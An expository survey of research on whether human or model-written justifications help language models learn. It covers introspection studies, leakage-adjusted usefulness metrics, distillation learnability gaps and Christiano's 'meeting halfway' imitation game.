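Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In their best-known study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had any effect. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions from a general theory of what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs, so an answer can be right only when the real cause is also a plausible one.

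Philosophers and psychologists still disagree about what this study shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of it pick the wrong targets for introspection. A shopper could correctly report how a fabric felt to her but be wrong about why she preferred it.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographed faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time, or about a quarter including those they said afterwards they had suspected. In the other cases, people explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

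According to the British Psychological Society, these explanations were no different from the genuine ones in emotional engagement, detail or confidence. A developer therefore could not remove them by keeping only the confident, detailed justifications. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall (2010) repeated the trick with shoppers who tasted jam or smelled tea. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

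These were quick judgements of taste with no correct answer. Experts who explain skilled decisions may do better, particularly if they had to reason their way to the decision.

The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that the reliability of a report depends on when and how one asks for it. They held that people can report what they are currently attending to. Someone who thinks aloud during a task reports their thoughts before forgetting them and doesn't need a theory about their own mind. If they explain a decision later, they have forgotten much of it and fill the gaps by inference. A Go player thinking aloud might say, "Cut here... no, he gets out... the other side, then," and an hour later, "I wanted to split his groups." The first report includes the search and the correction, which the second leaves out. But thinking aloud can't reveal a cause that the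 person never attended to, such as the position of the stockings, and skilled players notice a lot without attending to how they notice it.

A reason constructed afterwards can still teach something if it identifies a feature that matters. Suppose a strong player moves by instinct and then says the enemy group was short of space. That may not be why the player made the move, but if good players do attack groups that are short of space, the learner can still use the comment to find the right part of the board. *CoT Information* allows for this, since it doesn't require the comment to have caused the move.

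In the stocking study, a shopper who praises the knit of one pair names a property that all four pairs share, so her reason doesn't help predict her choice. In the face study, a man who has just rejected a face with earrings and then says he likes earrings would teach the learner the wrong preference. The value of an expert's justification depends largely on how good the expert's general theory of the subject is. A Go teacher's theory is probably quite good, and it could be worth learning even when it didn't produce the move.

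### Early experiments: helpful to read, harmful to write

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, distinguished three roles for human explanations. An explanation can be a target that the model learns to write, an input that it reads before answering, or a prior, which steers training towards some models over others. The same explanation could in principle improve a model in any of these roles, but four earlier projects that had used free-text explanations as targets found no improvement on the task. Hase and Bansal called it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model could learn to write coherent explanations without getting better at what it was explaining.

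Yao and colleagues later compared two of the roles directly. They trained T5-base, a language model with about 220 million parameters, in three ways on each of two collections. The figures are the share of questions the model answered correctly.

| Collection | No explanations | Explanation in the target | Explanation in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 69.5% | 64.6% | 87.8% |
| ECQA | 57.2% | 51.3% | 98.9% |

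Accuracy fell by five or six points when the model had to write the explanation, and rose a great deal when it could read a human one. The experiment was preliminary, with one model per setting. The model also had no explicit step for using its explanation to choose the answer, so an explanation could help only indirectly.

Much of the benefit in the last column probably comes from explanations that give away the answer. Sun and colleagues tested this on the CoS-E explanations they had sorted, again using T5-base. After training with explanations in the input, the model answered 96% of questions correctly when the explanation gave away the answer without adding knowledge, but only 58% when the explanation neither gave away the answer nor added knowledge. A model that never saw explanations answered 57% correctly overall.

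The paper's most encouraging result is on the 59 questions whose explanations added knowledge without giving away the answer. Accuracy on these rose from 40.7% to 59.9% when 5% of the training examples included explanations. The abstract reports this as a 47% improvement, which is a relative figure on a small sample. The baseline model was also given explanations that it had never been trained to use. For explanations with neither knowledge nor the answer, the same training raised accuracy by almost nine points, so nearly half of the 19-point gain could come from the model getting used to the format.

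Sun and colleagues also tested machine-written explanations, since a working system would have to write its own. They trained one model to write explanations in the style of ECQA and another to answer questions using them. The answering model got 93% of questions right with the crowd workers' explanations but 45% with the machine-written ones, which is worse than the 57% for answering without an explanation. The human explanations helped the model answer, but the model trained to imitate them couldn't write good enough ones itself.

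The researchers also found that the model had learned to use the order of the sentences rather than the reasoning. ECQA explanations always discuss the correct option first. A model that saw them in this order for just 5% of its training examples got 94% of questions right, but only 77% when the researchers shuffled the sentences.

### When a clearer explanation teaches less

Hase and Bansal built an artificial task to find out what makes an explanation usable. Each input was a list of 20 numbers, and the model had to say whether one number appeared more often than another. The first two entries determined which numbers to count. The first entry took 500 different values across only 5,000 training examples, so the model had few examples of each rule to learn from.

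The explanations gave two pairs of numbers for each value of a list's first entry, and the second entry showed which pair to count. Without explanations, the model got about 62% of the lists right, or 87% with ten times as many examples. When it could look up explanations from similar training examples, its accuracy rose above 98%.

They then tried explanations that gave only the pair to count. A person would find these easier, but the model's accuracy was about 75%. In the model's input, the explanation was just two more numbers at the end of a list, and the training data didn't make clear what they were for. Hase and Bansal warned that "we risk anthropomorphizing the model whenever we suppose its interpretation matches our own". Editing a justification to make it clearer to people may therefore make it harder for a model to use.

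Looking up human explanations gave no statistically significant gain on three real datasets. The largest difference was 0.63 percentage points, on a dataset where doubling the ordinary examples from 5,000 to 10,000 added 1.28 points. Hase and Bansal listed six conditions for success. Three concern the lookup system, but the other three seem to apply to training targets as well. The explanation must make something easier to infer than it is from the input alone, it must be relevant to other cases, and the model must be able to learn how to interpret it.

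### An early success with adjustment

*What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) used a simpler kind of justification, in which people highlight the words in a text that support their answer. One part of the system learned to choose the words, and another answered using only those words. Both parts used BERT, a language model from 2018.

The highlights contained useful information. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension task, an ordinary BERT model answered 68% of questions correctly from the full text and 74% from the highlighted words alone. But leaving words out of the highlights reduced accuracy much more than adding the same number of irrelevant words. Accuracy fell quickly as the researchers removed highlighted words, and the advantage over the full text was gone once they had removed about 40%.

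Training the system to copy the highlights exactly treats missing a word and choosing an extra one as equally bad. Carton and colleagues tried penalising missed words more than extra ones, having the system choose whole sentences, and marking the chosen words instead of hiding the rest. The table shows accuracy for the best combination of these changes.

| Task | No highlights | Copying the highlights | Best adjusted version |
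|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| E-SNLI | 89.7% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

Copying the human justifications as written hurt performance on two of the three tasks. The adjusted versions beat the baseline on all three, although the difference on E-SNLI wasn't statistically significant. The researchers picked these versions from as many as 72 variants, so the true gains may be a little smaller. Another drawback is that the best versions all marked words instead of hiding the rest, so the part of the model that answers could use the whole text, and the marked words no longer reliably showed what the answer depended on.

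About a quarter of the MultiRC highlights led the model to a wrong answer when it saw nothing else. Surprisingly, ignoring such highlights during training slightly lowered accuracy on all three tasks. Carton and colleagues thought this may have been because the model had fewer highlights to learn from.

### Newer evidence: it depends on the task

These early models were tiny by current standards and wrote poor explanations. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* reports a broader test, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 18 tasks. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales instead of people, and the researchers kept only those that reached the correct answer. This removes some of the defects found in human rationales, since every rationale comes from the same writer and leads up to the answer.

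Even so, accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 tasks compared with training on answers alone. It fell by 9.2 points on judging whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, though the drop shrank to 4.7 points after a search for better training settings. Accuracy rose by 50.9 points on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and by more than 40 on all four mathematics tasks. Calibration improved on 12 tasks, including at least five where accuracy fell.

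The researchers think difficulty explains the pattern, and tried three ways of measuring it. Rationales helped more on tasks where the answer-only model did badly, and on tasks where the original Llama 2 wrote longer reasoning. The length of GPT-3.5's reasoning showed no significant relationship. The fitted line for accuracy puts the break-even point where the answer-only model gets about 84% right. (The printed equation has a plus sign where the plotted trend needs a minus.)

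That line somewhat overstates the case. The gain is the accuracy with rationales minus the accuracy without them, so plotting it against the accuracy without them tends to produce a downward slope even by chance. A model that already gets 95% right also has little room to improve. The result for the length of Llama 2's reasoning avoids the first problem, so some link with difficulty is likely. But the exact break-even point is not very reliable.

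The content of the rationales seems to have caused the losses. When the researchers replaced the rationales with meaningless filler of the same length on three tasks, accuracy returned to roughly the answer-only level. They also read 100 cases that the answer-only model got right and the rationale-trained model got wrong. The reasoning was illogical in 57 cases, sensible but beside the point of the question in 18, and a mere repetition of the problem in 23. The answer contradicted the reasoning in only two. This suggests that on simple tasks, the model had mostly learned to write bad reasons and base its answers on them.

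MUSE (August 2026) comes closer to expert justifications. Its 32,557 records cover technical problems throughout scientific papers, and the rationales are meant to be the scientists' own. But models extracted and rewrote them. When another model checked a sample against the papers, it classified 74% of the rationales as the scientists' real justification. Both versions of each test model were trained with imitation and then reinforcement learning, so the results don't show the effect of imitation alone.

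Adding rationales to the training data helped one of the two models, compared with training on solutions alone. GPT-5 scored the models' solutions to 156 new problems from 1 to 10. With rationales, Qwen3-32B's average score rose from 3.09 to 3.80 for novelty and from 3.22 to 4.05 for technical detail. GPT-5 chose the rationale-trained version on 63% of problems and the solution-only version on 21%. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, no difference was significant.

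Neither model ended up better than it was before this training. The original Qwen3-32B scored 4.21 for novelty and 4.53 for technical detail, so the rationales only made the fine-tuning less harmful. The gain from rationales also had no measurable link with problem complexity. That doesn't fit easily with the pattern in the 18 tasks, though MUSE compared problems of one general kind and the other study compared very different tasks. In both models, gains were larger when the rationale-trained version elaborated its solutions more, so some of the improvement may reflect GPT-5 scoring fuller answers higher.

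## Measuring whether a justification can be learned and whether it helps

Training a model with and without justifications shows whether they help, but doing this for every possible way of writing them takes a lot of compute, so researchers look for quantities they can calculate before training. Two simple ones are the probability the model assigns to the justification, and how much adding the justification to the input raises the probability the model assigns to the right decision.

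### Probable text and useful text

Researchers usually report the first quantity as *perplexity*, which comes from the average log-probability per token:

$$\text{perplexity}(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|z|}\sum_{t=1}^{|z|} \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the learner's prediction of the next token is as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Text with low perplexity is in-distribution, meaning the learner might well have generated it.

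The second quantity is the *usefulness gain*:

$$\log p(y \mid x, z) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

The measure of whether a justification $z$ helps is positive when the learner assigns the right decision $y$ a higher probability with $z$ than without it. The training method LeAct uses this measure to filter candidate reasons.

Suppose the right move in a Go position is a cut, and the learner gives it a probability of 0.20. Here are three justifications, with invented numbers:

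| Justification | Perplexity | Probability of the cut after reading | Usefulness gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the whole fight in an expert's shorthand | 60 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| B: "White has one eye and no room for another if Black cuts" | 6 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| C: "The right move is the cut" | 3 | 0.99 | 1.60 |

In a new position, the learner has to write the justification itself. Suppose that after training it writes B justifications correctly 70% of the time and A justifications correctly 10% of the time, and that with a wrong justification its chance of finding the right move stays at 0.20. Its overall chance of finding the right move is then 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.41 using B and 0.26 using A. A would be the better choice if the learner could write A justifications correctly more than 35% of the time.

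With C, the learner must write the right move before it can read it. It writes the right move 20% of the time and then almost always plays it, so it plays no better than before.

Ranking by usefulness gain alone would therefore put C first and B last. Ranking by perplexity alone would also favour C, or a platitude such as "This move strengthens Black's position", whose usefulness gain is only about 0.04. Combining the two measures also fails here, because C scores best on both.

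Perplexity before training is also an imperfect guide to what the learner can learn, because training changes the probabilities from which perplexity is calculated. An unfamiliar abbreviation may have high perplexity at first and become easy to predict after a few examples.

### Justifications that give away the answer

C is an example of *leakage*, where a justification simply reveals the answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, made an early attempt to correct for it. They measured how much an explanation helped one model, the simulator, predict another model's answer. An explanation counted as leaking if the simulator could predict the answer from the explanation alone, without the question. They then averaged the change in accuracy separately for the two groups:

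$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{leaking}} + \Delta_{\text{not leaking}}\right)$$

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 35 points, while the other 10 lower it by 10 points. The ordinary average is a gain of 30.5 points, but the adjusted score is 12.5 because it weights the two groups equally.

By this test, about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E leaked, as did about 97% of those in e-SNLI. The test counts lucky guesses as leaks, which may partly explain why the CoS-E figure is so much higher than the roughly half that Sun and colleagues found by hand. Hase and colleagues did not think a leaking explanation was necessarily bad. A good reason often makes the answer obvious, and in the example above, B mentions the cut as well.

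Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, returned to log-probabilities but changed the starting point. They compared each explanation with a vacuous one that only joins the question and the answer, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." If $b$ is the vacuous explanation, the score is

$$\log g(y \mid z, b) - \log g'(y \mid b)$$

where $g$ and $g'$ are two models trained to predict the answer, one with the real explanation and one without. Repeating the answer should then add nothing, because $b$ already contains it. Unfortunately, if $g'$ can read the answer in $b$, a good explanation has almost nothing left to add either.

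*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) first uses a small model to find the words in a justification that give the answer away. Another model rewrites those words as if the answer were different. The final model trains on both versions and is penalized for relying on anything that changed between them. The corrected score is the usefulness gain under this final model. The table compares the methods on yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, where the human justifications are lists of relevant facts.

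| Justification | Uncorrected gain | Compared with a vacuous explanation | Corrected by Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human facts | 0.121 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Human facts, then "The answer is True" | 0.673 | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer in one sentence | 0.505 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| "The answer is True" | 0.673 | 0.147 | 0.038 |

On a yes-or-no question, the largest possible gain from an even guess is log 2, or about 0.69, so without a correction, a justification that just states the answer scores close to the maximum. Both versions of the human facts score above the two empty justifications only in the last column. The scores in that column also rank explanations from four language models in the same order as human raters did, but so does the uncorrected gain, so this agreement isn't evidence for the correction.

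All three methods measure how much a model gains from *reading* a justification, not whether it could write an equally good one. Correcting the gain makes a developer less likely to choose C over B, but doesn't help them choose between A and B.

### The learnability gap

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of training directly in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*. They used *distillation*, in which a learner trains on text written by another model, its teacher, so none of the reasoning traces came from people. The learners were ten models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, and the training problems were 7,500 questions from the MATH dataset.

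The researchers compared long traces, which try several approaches and go back when one fails, with short ones that go straight to the solution. They also compared traces from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with traces from a 3-billion-parameter one. If $P$ is a learner's average score on five mathematics tests after training, the two *learnability gaps* are

$$\Delta_{\text{Long}} = P_{\text{Long}} - P_{\text{Short}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{Large}} = P_{\text{Large}} - P_{\text{Small}}$$

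A negative gap means that the learner did better with the simpler traces.

| Learner | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
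| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Every learner with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short traces, and every larger one did better with long traces. The evidence on teacher size is weaker. The small teacher was better only for the three smallest learners, and both 3-billion-parameter models did slightly better with the large teacher.

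Model size probably doesn't fully explain the gap. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that specialised in mathematics had a much smaller gap for long traces than a general model of the same size, so Li and colleagues suspect that small models lack knowledge the long traces rely on. The tokens whose ranking changed most during training were stylistic, such as "wait" and "But". In one example, a small model trained on long traces kept repeating its reasoning and never stopped, apparently because it had learned to reconsider but not when to finish.

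They addressed this by mixing the two kinds, with one long trace for every four short ones. Qwen2.5-3B then averaged 45.9, compared with 43.4 when trained on short traces alone and 40.3 on long ones alone. Llama-3.2-3B reached 35.1, compared with 33.1 and 32.5. The learner trained on the mix wrote traces averaging about 1,250 tokens, compared with 576 for the one trained on short traces and 3,385 for the one trained on long traces.

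These gains are less certain than they look because the five tests count equally, although some are tiny. Qwen2.5-3B gained 2.5 points over short traces, but 1.5 of them come from solving three more problems on one competition. The researchers also used these five tests to identify the best mixture, which had 20% long traces. The improvement from 61.0 to 64.7 on the much larger MATH test is better evidence that mixing helps.

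Shorter traces can also be worse if the teacher has cut steps that the learner needs. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 study of post-training, compared two equally accurate teachers, one of which had learned to reason briefly under a length penalty. Learning from that teacher's token preferences lowered the learner's accuracy from 58.96% to 56.88%.

### Predicting the result before training

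Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, looked for a score that would predict such results. They trained five learners on traces from each of 11 teachers, using the same 5,000 mathematics problems. A teacher's own ability poorly predicted how well its learners did. Qwen-2.5-3B reached 29.6% after training on traces from DeepSeek-R1, which itself scored 91.1%, but 34.2% after training on traces from Qwen-3-8B, which scored 82.5%. *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* (2026) found a rank correlation of −0.07 between nine teachers' ability and their learners' results, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship.

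Perplexity was a somewhat better measure, but lower perplexity did not always lead to a higher score. For Qwen-2.5-7B, traces from Magistral-Small had a perplexity of about 1.7 and led to a score of 47.6%. Traces from Qwen-3-8B, with a perplexity of 1.9, led to 52.0%, and traces from GPT-OSS-20B, with a perplexity of 3.9, led to 42.7%. This may be because very familiar traces contain little new to learn and very unfamiliar ones are too hard to learn from.

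Yang and colleagues therefore combined two properties of each token. One is its surprisal, $s_t = -\log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})$, and the other is its rank $r_t$, which is 1 for the learner's most probable next token, 2 for the second, and so on. Their *rank-surprisal ratio* is

$$\text{RSR}(z) = \frac{\sum_t \min(r_t, 100)}{\sum_t s_t}$$

and lower is better. A token with probability 0.05 that is still the learner's second choice has a ratio of 2/3.0, or about 0.7. A token with probability 0.0005 and rank 90 has a ratio of about 12. One that the learner already expects with probability 0.98 has a ratio of about 50, though it adds little to either sum. The best traces contain many tokens that the learner would seldom choose but would at least consider.

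This ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the learners' results, compared with 0.49 for surprisal alone. When the researchers chose one of 33 traces for each problem, choosing the one with the lowest ratio brought Qwen-3-14B to 78.6%, compared with 73.4% for the lowest surprisal and 70.2% for a random choice.

The correlation is based on only 11 teachers per learner and is sensitive to the cap on the rank. It falls to 0.70 with a cap of 50 or no cap, and to 0.82 with a cap of 500. Unlike the usefulness gain, the ratio could give a high score to an irrelevant remark, because the paper treats surprising text as informative whether or not it helps with the answer.

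Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, define learnability as the speed at which the training loss falls. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and training follows its gradient in very small steps, then

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{ds} = -\rho\,\mathcal{L}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\|^2}{\mathcal{L}}$$

where $s$ is training time. A trace with a high $\rho$ lets the loss fall by a large fraction per step. Computing the gradient for every trace would be slow, so they estimate $\rho$ from the learner's predicted probabilities. They also keep the selection from collapsing onto a single trace.

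The method tends to select traces where the learner is wrong and puts much of its probability on a few wrong tokens. With one trace per problem, it brought Qwen-2.5-7B to an average of 58.0%, compared with 50.9% for the rank-surprisal ratio and 46.4% for the most probable traces. Across the 11 teachers, the score had a Pearson correlation of 0.69 with results on one competition.

The two studies used the same collection of traces but differ on which teachers are good. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the three worst teachers in the study by Yang and colleagues were Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus and the two GPT-OSS models. Yu and colleagues place all three among the teachers whose learners did well.

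Part of the reason may be that they scored the learners differently. Yang and colleagues averaged over four attempts at each problem, whereas Yu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts was right (pass@5). A learner with a 30% chance of solving each problem on any attempt averages 30% but has a pass@5 of 83%. One that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest gets 50% on both. The average is more relevant for a program that has to choose one move.

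A fast-falling loss may also just mean that the learner is picking up the phrasing. Other methods add more conditions. *Tailoring the Curriculum* (2026) combines reasoning quality with the learner's ability and how difficult the reasoning is for the learner. *MI-Distillation* (2026) first discards traces with wrong answers, then looks for surprising tokens that the learner can still learn.

### Letting a weaker model continue the reasoning

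In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether a weaker model could use a stronger model's reasoning trace without any training. They gave the weaker model the first few per cent of the trace, had it finish the problem, and repeated this with longer and longer portions. The trace's *transfer utility* is the weaker model's average accuracy across these cut-off points. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 models on mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. The weaker models had 3.8 billion and 1 billion parameters.

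More accurate models tended to write traces with lower transfer utility (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models but ranked eleventh in transfer utility. There were exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which ranked third in accuracy and first in transfer utility. Longer traces generally helped more, but controlling for length barely changed the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility.

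Leakage could inflate this measure too, since many traces contain the answer well before the end. Roytburg and colleagues therefore recalculated it using only the part of each trace before the right answer first appeared. The new rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the originals, so early answers don't explain most of the differences.

Transfer utility may also indicate how well a model works as a teacher. Six of these models, or versions of them, were teachers in the study by Yang and colleagues. DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Qwen-3-8B had higher transfer utility than Magistral-Small and the two GPT-OSS models. For three of the five learners, every model in the higher group was also a better teacher than every model in the lower group. Six teachers are too few to confirm the relationship.

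A weak model may find it easier to check traces that it can continue, which bears on Christiano's hope that people could find mistakes in justifications. On mathematics problems with inserted errors, transfer utility correlated at 0.90 with the share of a weak model's error reports that were right. On the science questions, the relationship disappeared after controlling for length. The researchers caution that traces legible to a weak model may not be legible to a person.

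### Text written by people

Perplexity and usefulness gain apply to human text as they do to model text, but most of the evidence on how well such scores predict training results comes from model-written mathematics. The closest test with expert writing used summaries of court opinions, not justifications. Elaraby, Elhady and Litman (2026), in *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization*, trained models on 1,000 summaries written by experts or by other models, then measured how many of the key facts in a case the trained models' own summaries covered.

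Depending on the learner, median perplexity was between 34.1 and 76.5 for the expert summaries and between 9.7 and 19.3 for summaries by Qwen3-14B. Training on the expert summaries lowered the coverage of an 8-billion-parameter learner from 65.8% to 52.6%, while training on Qwen3-14B's raised it to 78.1%. Some of the resulting summaries were fluent but left out the court's decision. The smallest learner, with 0.6 billion parameters, improved from 40.8% to 59.9% with the expert summaries, so unfamiliar human text can still help a model that starts out badly.

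Two learners from other model families showed the same pattern, so this was not just a matter of learners copying their own family. But Elaraby and colleagues stress that the link with perplexity is only a correlation. They also cut the training documents off at 4,096 tokens, so some expert summaries may describe parts of an opinion that the learner never saw, a problem that lower perplexity would not fix.

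The StrategyQA scores are more direct evidence about human justifications. After the correction for leakage, the human lists of facts had a usefulness gain of 0.115, compared with 0.283 for GPT-4's explanations. The human lists contain the essential facts but omit the steps that connect them, so didactic shortcuts may account for some of the difference. The gain also depends on the evaluating model. With DeBERTa instead of T5, it was 0.381 for the human lists and 0.474 for GPT-4's explanations.

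The rank-surprisal ratio is harder to apply to human text. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the traces in the detailed comparison had perplexities between about 1.7 and 3.9, far below those of the expert summaries. Summaries are less predictable than long mathematical reasoning whoever writes them, but the human text is still well outside the range where the ratio has been shown to work. Yang and colleagues have not tested it on other kinds of reasoning, such as code or everyday questions. They suggest that when no available trace suits a learner, the ratio could guide how traces are rewritten as well as which are chosen.

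## Changing how the human works so that the AI can copy it

Scores such as perplexity and usefulness gain help a developer choose among existing justifications. Christiano wanted to start earlier, by having the human work in a way the AI can copy.

Imitation can go badly wrong when the AI can't work the way the human does. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, a person shows a robot how to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and the pile collapses the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does.

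The developer wants the robot to stack slowly, but this person never demonstrates that. The person does fail in 5% of attempts, so the closest imitation is a robot that fails every time. An observer who sees one attempt and guesses whether it came from the person or the robot is right 97.5% of the time if the robot always fails, and 100% of the time if it always stacks slowly.

Christiano's remedy, which he called "meeting halfway", is for the person to adapt as well. In this case, the person would also take ten seconds. The robot could then succeed by copying the demonstrations.

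### Hugh, Arthur and Eva

Christiano described the method on Arbital as a game with three players. Hugh is a person, Arthur is the AI in training, and Eva is another AI, the evaluator. The task might be to write an explanation of a certain quality.

1. Hugh and Arthur each write one.
2. Eva reads both and guesses which is Hugh's.
3. Arthur changes how it writes so that Eva will take its work for Hugh's.
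4. Hugh changes how he writes so that Eva will take his work for Arthur's, but he must still do the task every time.
5. Eva learns from its wrong guesses, and they play again.

Arthur learns to do the task without being scored on it, only because Hugh always does it and Eva can tell success from failure, so a failure would give Arthur away. The game ends when one of the players is stuck. Training has worked if Eva can no longer tell Hugh and Arthur apart. It has failed if Hugh can't do the task while looking like Arthur, or if Arthur can't look like Hugh.

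Christiano said that Arthur ends up with the abilities of the "intersection" of Arthur and Hugh. The table, whose figures are invented, shows three ways to judge whether a group of stones in Go is dead.

| Method | Can Hugh use it? | Can Arthur use it? | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the shape from long experience | Yes | No | 95% |
| Writing out the main replies to each move | Yes | Yes | 85% |
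| Searching a million positions | No | Yes | 99% |

Eva can't rely on written-out replies to tell Arthur, the AI, from Hugh, the human, because whichever player she associates with them, the other can pass for him by writing them. The game can therefore settle with both players writing out replies. Arthur is then right 85% of the time, which is worse than either player could do alone.

Without the middle row, Eva could always tell Hugh and Arthur apart, even though both can judge the group. Christiano gives the example that if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, they have no way of moving in common.

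More exactly, Eva tries to divide the ways of doing the task into a "human" set and an "AI" set, so that Hugh can't succeed with any method in the AI set and Arthur can't succeed with any method in the human set. If Eva can't learn such a division, the abilities Hugh and Arthur share are enough to do the task.

This makes the intersection depend on Eva. If Eva is too weak to tell a sound list of replies from a nonsensical one, Arthur can pass by writing nonsense. But a sharper Eva might pick up on small habits of wording that Hugh can't suppress and Arthur can't copy. The two would then have no method in common, even though those habits have nothing to do with Go.

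### Where the game comes from

The game between Arthur and Eva is essentially a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. One network produces imitations, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real examples. Let $p_H(y)$ and $p_A(y)$ be the probabilities that Hugh and Arthur produce an output $y$, and let $D(y)$ be the discriminator's estimate of the chance that $y$ is Hugh's. Training the discriminator maximises

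$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_H}\left[\log D(y)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_A}\left[\log(1 - D(y))\right], \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad D^*(y) = \frac{p_H(y)}{p_H(y) + p_A(y)}$$

Against the robot that always fails, a collapsed pile scores 0.05/1.05, or about 0.05. Against a perfect imitation, every output scores 0.5. GAIL, a 2016 method, applies the same idea to sequences of actions. According to *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026), GAIL amounts to minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the expert's behaviour and the learner's differ. In both methods $p_H$ is fixed and only the imitator adapts, whereas meeting halfway lets Hugh change $p_H$ too.

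Christiano also compared his game on Arbital with a 2004 method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, in which a linear classifier has Eva's role. The classifier gives each feature of the behaviour a weight, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then looks for behaviour that the classifier labels as the expert's. The classifier has to separate the expert from every strategy the algorithm has tried so far. If it only responded to the latest one, the algorithm could keep returning to strategies it had already tried.

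Abbeel and Ng assumed that the algorithm can pursue any such goal as well as the expert can. Christiano describes a case where this assumption fails, a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star but the AI can't learn to. The classifier may learn to label any player who collects a star as human. An AI trained on this rule spends its time trying to collect stars and may score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score without collecting any.

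In Christiano's solution, the human finds out what the classifier has learned and stops collecting stars. The classifier then trains again and finds another difference, which the human also tries to remove while still scoring as high as possible. With a linear classifier, the human might only need to read the weights.

### Reasons that both could give

When this scheme is applied to justifications, the human gives only reasons that the learner could learn to give. Suppose Hugh explains a move with "Black's shape is thin", and Arthur writes "thin" about positions more or less at random. Eva will learn that correct uses of "thin" come from Hugh. Hugh can instead write, "White can cut at two points here." If Arthur can learn to find cutting points, Eva can no longer use this reason to tell them apart. Hugh adjusts the justification as he writes it, so nobody has to rewrite it later.

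The easiest way for Hugh to sound like Arthur, though, is to write something empty. Both can write "This move strengthens Black's position", and Eva can't tell who wrote it. Hugh's duty to do the task is the only protection against this, so the task has to include giving a reason that favours this move over others, and Eva has to be able to recognise such a reason.

Eva may also need to see things that Arthur can't. In the earlier example, the doctor admits a patient because she looks pale, but Arthur has only the lab results. If Eva also has only the lab results, "she looked pale" is as believable from Arthur as from the doctor. If Eva can see the patient too, she can tell Arthur from the doctor by its guesses about the patient's appearance, so the doctor has to look for a reason in the lab results, which Arthur also has.

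Arguments between players could make empty imitation harder. In a variant Christiano describes on Arbital, Bob criticises Alice's justifications, and the evaluator reads the whole exchange before guessing which players, if any, were human. If Alice writes that a group in Go is dead and Bob names a move that saves it, Alice has to answer as a human would, and knowing how such comments usually sound doesn't help her much.

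The players may learn to win the argument even though nobody rewards them for it. If human players usually win, the evaluator can treat winning as a sign of being human. Winning here means convincing a typical human observer, so an evaluator could end up favouring persuasive arguments over correct ones. A human playing Alice would also have to avoid rebuttals that the AI could never find.

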